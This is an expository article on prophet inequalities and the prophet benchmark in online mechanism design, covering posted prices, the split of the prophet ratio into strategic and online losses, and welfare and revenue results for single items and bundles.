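# The prophet benchmark in online mechanism design

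## What the prophet knows and where the comparison comes from

A prophet inequality is a theorem in optimal stopping, the branch of probability that studies when to stop waiting and act. It compares a gambler and a prophet who face the same sequence of random offers. The gambler sees the offers one at a time and must take or refuse each before the next appears, while the prophet sees them all beforehand and picks the best. The inequality bounds how far, on average, the gambler can fall behind the prophet.

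Since 2007, computer scientists and economists have also used the prophet as a benchmark for auctions, sales and hiring in which people arrive one after another. The prophet has an extra advantage in these settings. A gambler watching random numbers sees each number when it appears, but a shopkeeper cannot see what a customer would be willing to pay, and the customer has a reason not to say. The prophet knows what both the current customer and later customers would pay, and a single ratio between the prophet's result and the shopkeeper's combines the effects of these two advantages.

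### The stopping problem

In the basic problem, a gambler faces n non-negative values, v₁ to vₙ, each drawn independently from its own distribution. The gambler knows all n distributions at the start but sees the values one at a time, and must either take the current value, which ends the game, or give it up for good. The prophet's expected result is E[max vᵢ], the average of the largest value over all possible runs.

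A gambler who can calculate will work backwards from the end, as Ma (2025), in *4.5 Proofs of the basic Prophet Inequality*, sets out. Let Jᵢ be the expected reward of someone who reaches the i-th value with nothing taken so far. After the last value there is nothing left to win, so Jₙ₊₁ = 0, and before that

Jᵢ = E[max{vᵢ, Jᵢ₊₁}].

The best rule is to take vᵢ exactly when it is at least Jᵢ₊₁, the expected value of continuing. J₁ is the highest expected value any gambler can achieve.

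Dütting (2024), in *Prophet Inequalities*, plays the game with four values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The recursion gives cutoffs of about 0.695 for the first value, 0.625 for the second and 0.5 for the third; the gambler takes the last value whatever it is. In Dütting's run the values are 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The gambler refuses 0.4, takes 0.8 and so misses the 0.9 that the prophet collects. Over all possible runs the gambler averages 0.742, about 93% of the prophet's average of 0.8.

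Other distributions can leave the gambler with a smaller fraction, but for any n and any distributions with finite E[max vᵢ], the gambler has a stopping rule whose expected reward is at least half of E[max vᵢ]. No fraction above one half works for every list of distributions. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a single run may still leave the gambler with nothing. It also depends on the gambler knowing the distributions. Dütting points out that if an adversary chooses the values and the gambler knows no distributions, the best plan is to pick a position at random, which guarantees only 1/n of the largest value in expectation.

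### From a quarter to a half to a single cutoff

Krengel and Sucheston (1977) published the first inequality of this type in *Semiamarts and finite values*, a three-page note on relatives of the martingale, which models a fair game. According to a footnote in *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012), that first result guaranteed the gambler a quarter of the prophet's expectation. The guarantee rose to one half a year later. Krengel and Sucheston credited this best possible constant to D. J. H. Garling, which is why the theorem usually carries three names. In *Ratio Comparisons of Supremum and Stop Rule Expectations*, Hill and Kertz then made the inequality strict by showing that the gambler can do slightly better than half for any finite list of values with finite positive expectations.

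The result that mattered most for auctions simplified the gambler's rule. The best rule needs a new cutoff for every value, but Samuel-Cahn (1984) showed in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables* that one cutoff, fixed before the game begins, is enough to guarantee half of the prophet's expectation. The cutoff is a median m of the largest value, so the largest value is about as likely to be above m as below it. Depending on the distributions, the gambler achieves the guarantee by stopping either at the first value that is at least m or at the first that is strictly above it.

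A threshold fixed in advance, which the first high enough value meets, looks much like a price tag. Explaining why this similarity is useful requires some terms from economics.

### Buyers who keep their values to themselves

Mechanism design is the study of how to achieve a goal when the participants have goals of their own. A mechanism is a rule that uses the participants' reports to determine who gets what and how much each pays. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities and Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Weinberg, 2012) introduces mechanism design as seemingly unrelated to online selection.

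A seller has one item to sell. Each buyer has a private value v, the most they would pay for it. The seller may know from past sales how these values are distributed, but does not know a particular buyer's value. A buyer gains v − p from getting the item at price p, and nothing otherwise.

Now suppose that the seller asks for bids and charges the winner the winning bid. A buyer who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, so he or she will bid less, and the seller no longer learns who values the item most. If the winner instead pays the highest losing bid, the buyer's bid determines whether he or she wins but not the price, so bidding 10 is best whatever the rivals do. Economists call such a mechanism truthful, or incentive-compatible. Parkes (2007) defines a strict version in *Online Mechanisms*, in which reporting one's true information yields the highest gain whatever the others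 report. A weaker version, Bayesian truthfulness, requires only that honesty be best on average when the other participants are also honest and everyone knows the distributions.

Designers usually try to maximize either welfare, the total value that the winners place on what they get, or revenue, the total that they pay. If a buyer who values an item at 10 pays 6 for it, welfare is 10 and revenue is 6. The payment doesn't change welfare because it only moves money from one person to another.

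A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer made to a buyer on arrival. The price may change from one buyer to the next and the mechanism is still truthful, provided that each buyer arrives and leaves at a fixed time. Buyers can't change the offer by anything they claim, so, as *Identity-Truthful Online Decision-Making* (2026) explains, each buyer's best strategy is to accept if and only if the value exceeds the price.

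Many rules for online selection can be implemented as posted prices. Kleinberg and Weinberg call a rule monotone if raising a value never lowers its chance of selection. They observe that any deterministic monotone rule can be described by a list of thresholds, each of which depends only on what came earlier. A seller can announce each threshold as a price, and the buyer's yes or no then provides all the information needed at that point.

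### The 2007 paper

Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Sandholm made this translation in *Automated Online Mechanism Design and Prophet Inequalities* (2007). They had in mind sellers of tickets, search advertising and wireless access, who know roughly from past sales how values are distributed but cannot gather all their buyers at once. The standard truthful method for selling to buyers who are all present, a generalisation of the second-price auction, requires the seller to find the best allocation, which is generally impossible before the later buyers arrive.

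Their solution for a single item was Samuel-Cahn's cutoff. The seller posts the median m as a fixed price and sells to the first buyer who accepts. By the prophet inequality, expected welfare is at least half of what the prophet would achieve. Because the price never changes, a buyer gains nothing by pretending to arrive later or leave earlier, so the mechanism needs no separate rule to prevent this. For k identical items, they showed that one fixed price secures at least 1/(1 + √(8 ln k / k)) of the prophet's welfare once k is large enough, and this bound approaches 1 as k grows.

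The same paper also shows when such guarantees are impossible. A seller who knows the distribution of values but knows nothing about how many buyers will come cannot guarantee any constant fraction, even if all the values are drawn independently from one distribution. No useful fraction can be guaranteed when the values may depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

In a passage important to the benchmark's history, Hajiaghayi and colleagues explain that their ratios compare a mechanism with the best allocation available "with perfect foresight and without considering any incentive compatibility". The prophet thus has two advantages over the mechanism: it knows the future, and it can ignore buyers' incentives to misreport. For revenue, however, their formal definition uses a weaker benchmark, the most that a single fixed price could raise from the buyers who came, so the full prophet applies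 more to the paper's analysis of welfare than to its analysis of revenue.

Kleinberg and Weinberg credit this work with starting research on the link between the two subjects, and Dütting says it started a field in theoretical computer science. The link to revenue came later, through an accounting device called virtual values. The benchmark has changed little. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2026) still introduce their problem by comparing an employer who hires people as they appear with a prophet who knows in advance who will be available.

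### Four results to compare

*Static Pricing for Single Sample Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities* (2024) describes the prophet as someone who knows all the buyers' private valuations and need not observe them in sequence. In the original stopping problem, the prophet has only the second advantage over the gambler, who also sees each value on arrival. In a sale, a seller could have either advantage without the other. The seller might have every buyer present but not know what any of them would pay, or might know each buyer's valuation on arrival but not who comes next.

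Online uncertainty is the designer's ignorance of participants who have not yet arrived. Strategic uncertainty is the designer's ignorance of private information that participants reveal only if it suits them. Each can be present or absent, which gives four cases, each with its own expected result.

| | All participants present at once | Participants arrive in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Designer sees true values | P, the prophet benchmark | A, the online optimum |
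| Values are private | S, the second best | O, the best online mechanism |

Let W(x, v) be the designer's objective, such as welfare or revenue, when the outcome is x and the true values are v.

- P = E[max W(x, v)], where the maximum runs over all feasible outcomes and the prophet chooses a new one for each v.
- S is the highest E[W] that a truthful mechanism can reach with everyone present.
- A is the highest E[W] for a decider who learns each true value on arrival, needs nobody's cooperation and does not know the later values. In the stopping problem, A is J₁.
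- O is the highest E[W] that a truthful mechanism can reach when participants arrive in sequence.

If no single mechanism is best, S and O denote the limit that mechanisms can approach. Participants can refuse to take part in all four cases, so even a prophet who wants revenue cannot charge a buyer more than the item is worth to them.

Economists have long called P the first best and S the second best. *Auction Design for Value Maximizers with Budget and Return-on-spend Constraints* (2023) defines the first best as the best result for a designer who knows all the information. For revenue from ordinary buyers, this equals the greatest possible welfare, because such a designer charges every winner their full value. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) defines both quantities for markets with many buyers and sellers. Its second best is limited to mechanisms that are truthful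 in the Bayesian sense, leave nobody expecting a loss, and neither need outside money nor have money left over. The constraints that define S vary with the setting.

Researchers on online algorithms arrived at the prophet benchmark P in a different way. They usually compare an algorithm with the offline optimum, the best result possible when the whole input is known. *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (2022) notes that the first best closely resembles this optimum. But according to *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* (2020), work on online algorithms uses an optimum that drops the limits on information, while mechanism design without known distributions uses the best mechanism that still respects incentives. Online mechanism design took the prophet benchmark from a field that did not have to account for incentives.

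The word "prophet" does not always mean P, though. Dütting and colleagues use it for S, since their prophet knows which workers are available but must still offer each a large enough share of the reward to make effort worthwhile.

### Which results can exceed which

P is at least as large as both S and A. For any given v, the prophet could have chosen the same outcome as a truthful mechanism or an online decider, so the prophet does at least as well for every v and therefore on average.

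O cannot exceed A, because a decider who sees the true values can work out what the best online mechanism would do with honest reports and copy it, including its payments.

That O cannot exceed S takes a little more care. Suppose that everyone is present from the start. The designer can collect all the reports, run the online mechanism on them in the order in which their owners would have come, and carry out whatever results. The participants still have no reason to lie. If honesty was the best plan after every possible history of earlier arrivals, it remains the best plan for someone who cannot see that history. So any expected result within reach online is within reach with everyone present. (The argument assumes that S and O use the same sense of "truthful" and treat the same information as private.)

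Either S or A can be larger. With two buyers whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a second-price auction achieves the prophet's welfare, so S is 2/3, while A, the online optimum, is 5/8. If the objective is revenue, A is still 5/8, but S falls to 5/12.

### Splitting the prophet ratio

Divide O by P, then multiply and divide by S, or else by A. As long as neither is zero,

O/P = (S/P) × (O/S) = (A/P) × (O/A).

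S/P measures the loss from private information when everyone is present. O/S measures the further loss from not knowing who comes later, for a designer who already has to respect incentives. In the other factorization, A/P measures the loss from not knowing the future when values are observable, and O/A measures the further loss from private information for someone who already decides online. The theorem of Krengel, Sucheston and Garling concerns only A/P and states that it is at least one half.

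The two routes always give the same product, but they can split the loss differently. Suppose a seller wants to maximize revenue from one item, and each of two buyers has a value again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prophet charges the higher value, which averages 2/3. The second buyer's value averages 1/2, so by the recursion given earlier the online optimum is E[max{v₁, 1/2}] = 5/8. By a theorem of Roger Myerson, the best truthful auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, which raises 5/12 on average. The best online mechanism offers the item to the first buyer at 5/8 and, if the first buyer refuses, to the second at 1/2. It sells to the first buyer with probability 3/8 and otherwise earns an average of 1/4 from the second, so its expected revenue is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(1/4) = 25/64.

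| Revenue, one item | Two buyers | Three buyers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| S | 0.417 | 0.531 |
| A | 0.625 | 0.695 |
| O | 0.391 | 0.483 |
| O/P | 0.586 | 0.645 |
| S/P, then O/S | 0.625, 0.938 | 0.708, 0.910 |
| A/P, then O/A | 0.938, 0.625 | 0.927, 0.695 |

With two buyers, the two routes happen to give exactly the same figures. Private information reduces revenue by 37.5%, and ignorance of the future reduces it by about 6%. With three buyers, ignorance of the future reduces revenue by 9% if it comes on top of private information and by 7% if it comes alone. This difference is small, and on either route most of the distance to the prophet in this problem comes from private information, not from the order in which buyers arrive. The figure 0.586 alone does not show this.

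The identity holds for each market separately, but theorems in this field usually concern the worst market in some class. If S/P is never below a and O/S is never below b, then O/P is never below ab. The true minimum of O/P may be well above ab, though, because a market where one of the two ratios is lowest may have a high value of the other.

A particular mechanism with expected result M may also fall short of O, for instance because its designer insisted on a single fixed price. Its prophet ratio is M/P = (M/O) × (O/P), so a poor ratio can have a third cause, that a better mechanism exists.

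### Ratios and a term with two meanings

Ratios here run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Much of the literature uses the reciprocal. Dütting defines the competitive ratio as a number α ≥ 1 such that the algorithm guarantees 1/α of the prophet's result, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues call a mechanism ρ-competitive in the same sense. A "2-approximation" or a "factor of 2" in those papers is a ratio of 1/2 here.

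Game theorists often use "strategic uncertainty" to mean a player's doubt about what the other players will do, rather than a designer's ignorance of private values. Participants in a mechanism that is truthful in Parkes's strict sense can ignore that doubt, since honesty is best whatever the others report. The designer's ignorance can still reduce revenue, however. The second-price auction with a minimum of 1/2 is truthful in this sense and raises 5/12, where the prophet would raise 2/3. Under Bayesian truthfulness, participants rely on the others being honest. In the hiring problem of Dütting and colleagues, each worker's best choice may depend on who else makes an effort, so players' doubts about one another can matter even when the employer knows every worker's costs.

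## One item sold to the buyer who values it most

Suppose a seller wants the item to go to the buyer who values it most, regardless of revenue. If all the buyers are present, a second-price auction achieves this even though their values are private. It gives the item to the highest-value buyer in every run, as the prophet would, so S = P for any distributions, and the seller does not need to know them.

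Because S/P equals 1, the identity O/P = (S/P) × (O/S) reduces to O/P = O/S. The best online mechanism's entire loss against the prophet therefore comes from buyers arriving one at a time.

For welfare, the route through A gives the same split. O equals A, so private values don't hurt a seller who has to decide online, just as they do no harm when everyone is present. The prophet ratio of the best online mechanism is therefore the gambler's ratio from the original stopping problem.

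### Posting half the prophet's average

Samuel-Cahn's median price guarantees half of P, and so does a price of P/2. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, 2014) proves the second guarantee by splitting welfare into the seller's revenue and the buyers' surplus, which is value minus payment. Let p = P/2, and let q be the probability that somebody buys at this price.

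Revenue is easy: the seller collects p with probability q, so expected revenue is qP/2.

The item goes unsold with probability 1 − q, so it is still available when buyer i arrives with at least that probability. Its availability depends only on the earlier buyers' values, which are independent of vᵢ, so buyer i's expected surplus is at least (1 − q) E[max{vᵢ − p, 0}]. The sum of max{vᵢ − p, 0} over all buyers is always at least max vᵢ − p, because the highest-value buyer alone contributes that much. Total expected surplus is therefore at least (1 − q)(P − p) = (1 − q)P/2.

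Welfare is the sum of the two:

qP/2 + (1 − q)P/2 = P/2.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the unknown q. If the item usually sells, revenue provides most of the guaranteed value, and if it usually doesn't, a buyer with a high value will usually find it unsold. With a price of δP, the same argument guarantees only a fraction of P equal to the smaller of δ and 1 − δ, which is largest when the price is half of P. The seller needs to know only P, not the separate distributions.

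Half of P is the guaranteed minimum, and most markets do better. In the earlier game with four values uniform between 0 and 1, P is 0.8, the best online rule averages 0.742, and the fixed price is 0.4. Someone buys with probability 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974, and a buyer who accepts has an average value of 0.7, so average welfare is 0.682, or 85% of P. Not knowing future values therefore loses 0.058, and using a single fixed price loses about another 0.060.

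### A sure value and a long shot

No mechanism can guarantee more than half of the prophet's expected value, as an example with two buyers shows. The first buyer always values the item at 1. The second values it at 1/ε with probability ε and at 0 otherwise. Dütting calls this second value a "longshot".

Selling to the first buyer yields 1. Waiting for the second yields ε × (1/ε) = 1 on average, and tossing a coin between the two plans also yields 1. The prophet takes 1/ε when it is coming and 1 when it isn't:

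P = ε × (1/ε) + (1 − ε) × 1 = 2 − ε.

The ratio of the seller's average value to the prophet's is 1/(2 − ε), which approaches one half as ε goes to zero. At ε = 0.01, the prophet averages 1.99 and the seller averages 1.

Private information does not cause this loss. The seller already knows the first buyer's value, and seeing the second buyer's value on arrival would not help, because by then the seller has already decided whether to sell to the first. If both buyers were present, a second-price auction would achieve the full 1.99. An online seller who met them in the opposite order would also achieve it by asking the long-shot buyer for 50 and then, if refused, asking the other buyer for 1.

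A ratio near one half can also come from keeping the price fixed. Feldman and colleagues describe a market in which every buyer has the same distribution. Suppose there are fifty buyers, each worth either 1 or 100, with a 1% chance that at least one is worth 100. P is again 1.99. A fixed price above 1 yields an average of at most 1, and a fixed price of 1 sells to the first arrival, for an average of about 1.02. A seller who can change the price can ask 50 of the first forty-nine buyers and 1 of the last, which always gives the item to a buyer with the highest value. Here O = P, so the fixed price causes the whole loss.

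### Turning a selection rule into prices

For one item, O = A because the gambler's best rule accepts vᵢ when it meets a cutoff, Jᵢ₊₁. A seller who cannot see vᵢ can post Jᵢ₊₁ as the price, and the buyer buys exactly when the rule would accept vᵢ.

A seller can replace any rule, even one that isn't a cutoff, with a sequence of prices without lowering expected welfare. Suppose a buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the rule accepts values between 0.2 and 0.6. A price of 0.6 also sells with probability 0.4, but it adds 0.32 to expected welfare, while the original rule adds 0.16. Ma proves that, in general, among all ways of accepting a buyer with probability x, accepting the top fraction x of the buyer's possible values yields the most. The swap doesn't affect later buyers, because the item is as likely to remain for them as before. Making the swap for each buyer in turn therefore gives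 the sequence of prices, with a coin toss where a value exactly equals the price.

Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2019) proved in *From pricing to prophets, and back!* that designing posted prices to maximize revenue is equivalent to designing threshold rules for the gambler. Earlier work had already proved one direction. If a threshold rule guarantees a fraction α of the prophet's result on the buyers' virtual values (a buyer's value minus the revenue the seller gives up to keep buyers with higher values truthful), then some posted prices guarantee a fraction α of the best truthful auction's revenue.

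Correa and colleagues proved the converse. Given any bounded distribution F for the gambler's offers, they construct buyers whose virtual values follow F. A buyer at quantile y has a value equal to the average of F above quantile y. For example, if the gambler's offers are uniform between 0 and 1, the matching buyers have values uniform between 1/2 and 1. A pricing scheme for those buyers can be converted into thresholds for the gambler with the same ratio, so limits on what gamblers can achieve also apply to posted prices.

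This equivalence assumes that one number describes each buyer and that the seller knows the distributions, which must be independent and bounded, with positive density. Its benchmark for the pricing problem is S for revenue, not P, so it does not establish O = A for welfare.

### Price lists for bundles

Several different items raise a new difficulty, because the designer has to decide which bundle a buyer gets and a single cutoff no longer describes that choice. The best online rule still translates into prices. Let Jᵢ₊₁(R) be the expected welfare from the buyers after i if the set R of items remains. The best rule gives buyer i the bundle T that maximizes v(T) + Jᵢ₊₁(R∖T), where R∖T is what is left after removing T. Now charge, for each bundle,

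π(T) = Jᵢ₊₁(R) − Jᵢ₊₁(R∖T),

which is what later buyers can expect to lose if T goes. A buyer who maximizes v(T) − π(T) picks the same bundle as the rule. So O = A here too, at least if the designer knows the distributions and the order of arrival, and the values are independent.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Power of Posted-price Mechanisms for Prophet Inequalities*, proved more generally that any online allocation rule can be converted into a pricing rule that assigns outcomes with exactly the same probabilities and has at least as much expected welfare. Dütting, Feldman, Kesselheim and Lucier had asked in 2017 whether some prophet inequalities could not be achieved with prices, and this result shows that all of them can.

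The construction treats one buyer at a time, taking the earlier buyers' outcomes as settled:

1. Compute the probability with which the original rule would give this buyer each outcome x, averaging over the buyer's possible valuations and over the earlier valuations that fit the outcomes so far.
2. Among all ways of assigning outcomes to valuations that keep those probabilities, find the one with the highest expected value.
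3. Use the prices that come out of this optimization.

Step 2 is an optimal transport problem, the kind that arises in shipping goods from warehouses to shops when the total at each end is fixed. By linear programming duality, its solution comes with a number π(x) for each outcome and ψ(v) for each valuation such that ψ(v) + π(x) is never less than v(x), and equals v(x) whenever a buyer with valuation v receives x. Hence, for any other outcome x′,

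v(x) − π(x) = ψ(v) ≥ v(x′) − π(x′).

At prices π, the buyer wants the outcome that the solution assigns. Each outcome is as likely as before, so the distribution of what remains for later buyers is unchanged, and the same argument applies to each of them.

The designer must know the distributions of the valuations, which have to be independent, and must recognise each buyer on arrival to use the right distribution, but need not know the order of arrival. The result does not cover buyers who can hide their identity or arrival time. Prices can differ between buyers and can depend on what has already happened. They apply to whole outcomes, so a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices. Banihashem and colleagues also give a version that works from samples and loses only a factor of 1 − ε, but its running time grows with the number of possible outcomes. With m items there are 2ᵐ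 bundles, so for large auctions the theorem shows that suitable prices exist but does not give a practical way to find them.

### Half the optimum from item prices

When all buyers are present at once, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to many items. It chooses the allocation with the highest reported welfare and charges each buyer the loss that their presence causes the others. Honest reporting is again best, and Chawla, Dang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Unit Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* that the mechanism reaches the prophet's welfare without any knowledge of the distributions. So S = P still holds if computing time is unlimited. Finding the best allocation can be intractable, which is a separate obstacle from either kind of uncertainty.

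How much welfare an online seller can guarantee depends on how buyers value bundles. Three classes, each containing the one before, matter most:

- A valuation is submodular if an extra item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it.
- A valuation is XOS, or fractionally subadditive, if there are several price-tag lists, each giving every item a fixed worth, and the value of any bundle is its total on whichever list rates it highest.
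- A valuation is subadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all bundles S and T.

For instance, a buyer may be fitting out either a kitchen or a workshop. The kitchen list has a stove at 8, a sink at 4 and a drill at 0, and the workshop list has the stove at 0, the sink at 3 and the drill at 6. This valuation is XOS but not submodular, since the sink adds 3 to the value of the drill alone but 4 to the value of the drill and stove together.

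Feldman and colleagues showed that for XOS buyers, and so for submodular ones, fixed item prices guarantee half of P. Every buyer faces the same prices, and the guarantee holds for any order of arrival. In the prophet's allocation, the list that determines a buyer's value assigns each item in the bundle a share of that value. The price of item j is Wⱼ/2, where Wⱼ is the item's expected share and the Wⱼ add up to P.

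The proof again splits welfare into revenue and surplus, this time item by item. If item j sells with probability qⱼ, its expected revenue is qⱼWⱼ/2. To bound the surplus, suppose each arriving buyer samples valuations for all the other buyers from the known distributions, computes the best allocation for the resulting market, and buys the items it assigns to them, skipping any that are already sold or whose credit is below their price. Across all buyers, this plan would yield an expected surplus of at least (1 − qⱼ)Wⱼ/2 from item j. Real buyers choose their favourite bundle, so they do at least as well, and total expected revenue and surplus is again at least P/2.

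The long-shot example rules out any better guarantee. So in the worst case, the simplest prices do as well for XOS buyers as any online rule, even one that sees each buyer's valuation on arrival.

The surplus half of the proof depends on buyers caring about what they pay. Some advertisers instead use bidding software that maximizes the value it obtains, as long as it spends no more than that value. Kroll and Reiffenhäuser (2026) show in *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* that the half-price rule then guarantees only a quarter of the optimum, and that no higher guarantee is possible for this rule.

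Extra supply reduces the loss. With at least k copies of each item, Chawla and colleagues give an online rule for XOS buyers that guarantees 1 − 1/√(k + 3) of P: one half for a single copy, two thirds for six and 90% for 97. A seller who fixes in advance how each item's price will rise as its copies sell can guarantee 1 − (k/(k + 1))ᵏ, which levels off at about 0.63. With item prices that respond to the whole history, the guarantee can still approach 1 as k grows. Since S = P throughout, these figures show how the loss from online uncertainty shrinks as stock grows, and how much of that improvement a simple price schedule misses.

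### Subadditive buyers

Item credits do not always exist outside the XOS class. Suppose a buyer values any one or two of three items at 1 and all three at 2. This valuation is subadditive, but any division of the 2 among the items credits some pair with more than its value of 1. The half-price proof relies on item credits, so it does not apply here.

For years the best guarantees for subadditive buyers shrank as the number of items, m, grew, first as 1/log m and later, with better results, as 1/log log m. José Correa and Andrés Cristi obtained the first constant guarantee, 1/6, in 2023. Their proof showed that such a rule exists but did not construct one, and Saha and Parashar (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, concluded that prices could not implement it. The reduction by Banihashem and colleagues applies to any rule, so it overturned that conclusion.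 However, it produces prices for bundles, and in 2025 Chawla and colleagues still knew of no prices for individual items with a constant guarantee.

By November 2026 the constant had risen to 1/4, and Cristi and Jiechen Zhang had proved that no online rule can guarantee 1/2. In the worst case, then, not knowing the future causes a strictly larger loss with subadditive buyers than with XOS buyers. Subadditive buyers' private information still adds nothing to that loss when the designer knows the distributions.

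### One sample per buyer

A seller who does not know the distributions, and has only one past valuation drawn from each buyer's distribution, can post the highest of these n samples as a fixed price and still achieve expected welfare of at least P/2. Ma's proof, which follows Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg, relies on symmetry. Each buyer's sample and real value come from the same distribution, so given the two numbers, either is equally likely to be the sample. The rule is truthful because it is a posted price. Azar, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2013) note in *Prophet Inequalities with Limited Information* that all their sample-based rules are monotone, so these too can run as posted prices when each buyer has a single number to report.

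In November 2026, Chawla and Dang proved in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* that one sample per buyer also guarantees a constant fraction of P, 1/120, for buyers with subadditive valuations. The guarantee holds for any order of arrival, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the valuations.

The first solution uses three samples per buyer. When a buyer arrives, the designer builds an imaginary market using two of the samples from every other buyer, then finds its best allocation, which gives the arriving buyer a tentative bundle. The designer then draws a random score for each item in that bundle. The scores replace the missing item credits because, against any fixed set of rival scores, the items on which this buyer has the higher score retain enough of the bundle's value on average. GPT-6.2 Astra, an AI model, proposed using random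 scores this way. Before the sale, the designer runs the same procedure on the remaining samples and sets each item's threshold to the highest score it receives. An arriving buyer gets every unsold item in the tentative bundle whose score exceeds its threshold.

This yields 1/30 of P, and a general conversion from three samples to one reduces this by a further factor of four. Chawla and Dang did not try to optimize the constant. They also show that computing suitable scores can take exponentially many queries to a valuation, although they identify a class of subadditive valuations for which the computation is fast.

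The result does not include a truthful implementation. The designer sees each valuation on arrival, and the rule includes no payments, so a buyer who could misreport might well gain by exaggerating. Buyers do not choose their bundles by comparing their values with the thresholds, even though the thresholds resemble prices. The general reduction does not provide a truthful implementation either, because it needs the probability of each outcome over a buyer's whole distribution, and one sample is not enough to determine that.

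For XOS buyers, Chawla and Dang had reached a guarantee of 1/10.4 from one sample a month earlier in *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026), again for a designer who sees the valuations. They credit Aviad Rubinstein and Sahil Singla with a truthful mechanism for buyers who come in a known order, but its one-sample guarantee is only of order 1/log log m.

| Buyers | Known distributions, truthful | One sample, valuations visible | One sample, truthful |
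|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS | 1/2 | 1/10.4 | order 1/log log m, known order |
| Subadditive | 1/4 | 1/120 | none given |

The equality O = A assumes that the seller knows the distributions. With one sample instead, a truthful seller of a single item can still achieve the same guarantee as a seller who sees the valuations, but nobody has shown this for bundles. The 1/120 guarantee therefore bounds the loss from not knowing the future or the distributions, but it is still unknown how much more would be lost if the valuations were private.

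## One item sold for revenue

Now suppose the seller of a single item wants to maximize revenue instead of welfare. P and A stay the same, because a designer who sees a buyer's value can charge all of it. S and O can fall, because a seller who cannot see values may have to leave buyers some of the gain.

Four small sales show how this affects the prophet ratio. The strategic factor is the part of the ratio due to private values (S/P on one route, O/A on the other), and the online factor is the part due to arrival in sequence (O/S and A/P, respectively).

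### One buyer and a range of equally good prices

Suppose a single buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 up to a cap h. For example, the value is at least 2 half the time, and it is exactly h with probability 1/h. A seller who charges any price p in this range earns p × 1/p = 1 on average. *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (Hart and Nisan, 2012) calls the version without a cap the equal-revenue distribution. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1/U follows the uncapped distribution, and the smaller of 1/U and h follows the capped one.

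Myerson proved that no truthful mechanism, even one that sells lottery tickets for the item, earns more from one buyer than the best take-it-or-leave-it price, so S = 1. There are no other buyers, so O = 1 as well.

The prophet charges the buyer's actual value. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that gives its chance of reaching each level p, so

P = ∫₀ʰ Pr(v ≥ p) dp = 1 + ∫₁ʰ (1/p) dp = 1 + ln h.

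The prophet ratio is therefore 1/(1 + ln h), which tends to zero as h grows.

| Cap h | P | O | O/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| e ≈ 2.72 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 1 | 0.303 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 7.91 | 1 | 0.126 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.82 | 1 | 0.067 |

With no cap, the buyer's average value is infinite and the seller still earns 1. *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* (2015) also uses just one buyer to show that no posted price can guarantee revenue equal to a constant fraction of the best possible welfare.

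None of this loss comes from not knowing the future, because a decider who sees the buyer's value on arrival earns the full 1 + ln h. So A = P, and the online factor is 1 on both routes.

No distribution of values between 1 and h gives a lower S/P than the equal-revenue buyer's. Hart and Nisan argue that if no price earns more than r, the buyer's value reaches p with probability at most r/p, since otherwise the price p would earn more than r. The buyer's average value is therefore at most r(1 + ln(h/r)). Because a price of 1 always sells, r is at least 1. So S/P is at least 1/(1 + ln h), which is the equal-revenue buyer's ratio.

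A seller can guarantee this fraction without knowing the distribution, as Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, explains. Let ρ = 1/(1 + ln h). The seller charges 1 with probability ρ and otherwise draws a random price between 1 and h, with density ρ/p at each price p. A buyer with value v then pays, on average,

ρ + ∫₁ᵛ p × (ρ/p) dp = ρv.

Every buyer pays the same fraction of their value on average, so the seller earns ρP whatever the distribution. A seller who knows the distribution therefore does no better in the worst case against the prophet than one who knows only its range.

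Researchers use equal-revenue distributions to test benchmarks for the same reason. According to *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*, the standard way to find a limit on what mechanisms can guarantee is to choose a distribution on which every sensible mechanism earns the same amount, then compare that amount with the benchmark's average. For one buyer and the benchmark P, the ratio of the two is 1/(1 + ln h).

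Replacing the prophet with the online optimum would not help here. Some recent work compares algorithms with A instead of P, and *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (2024) calls the resulting guarantees philosopher inequalities. These guarantees usually measure how much an algorithm loses by having to run quickly, but for one item the best online rule is itself quick to compute, as *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (2025) notes. Also, A/P is always at least one half for both welfare and revenue, while the strategic factor for revenue has no positive lower bound.

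### Thinner tails

The equal-revenue buyer is an extreme case. Much of the average value comes from rare, very high values, and a price high enough to profit from them loses nearly all the other sales. For many distributions, a simple price does reasonably well. Hart and Nisan point out that a seller who charges the median value sells at least half the time, and so earns at least half the median. This revenue is a decent fraction of the average value whenever the median is. For the equal-revenue buyer, the median is 2 for any h of at least 2, while the average keeps rising with h.

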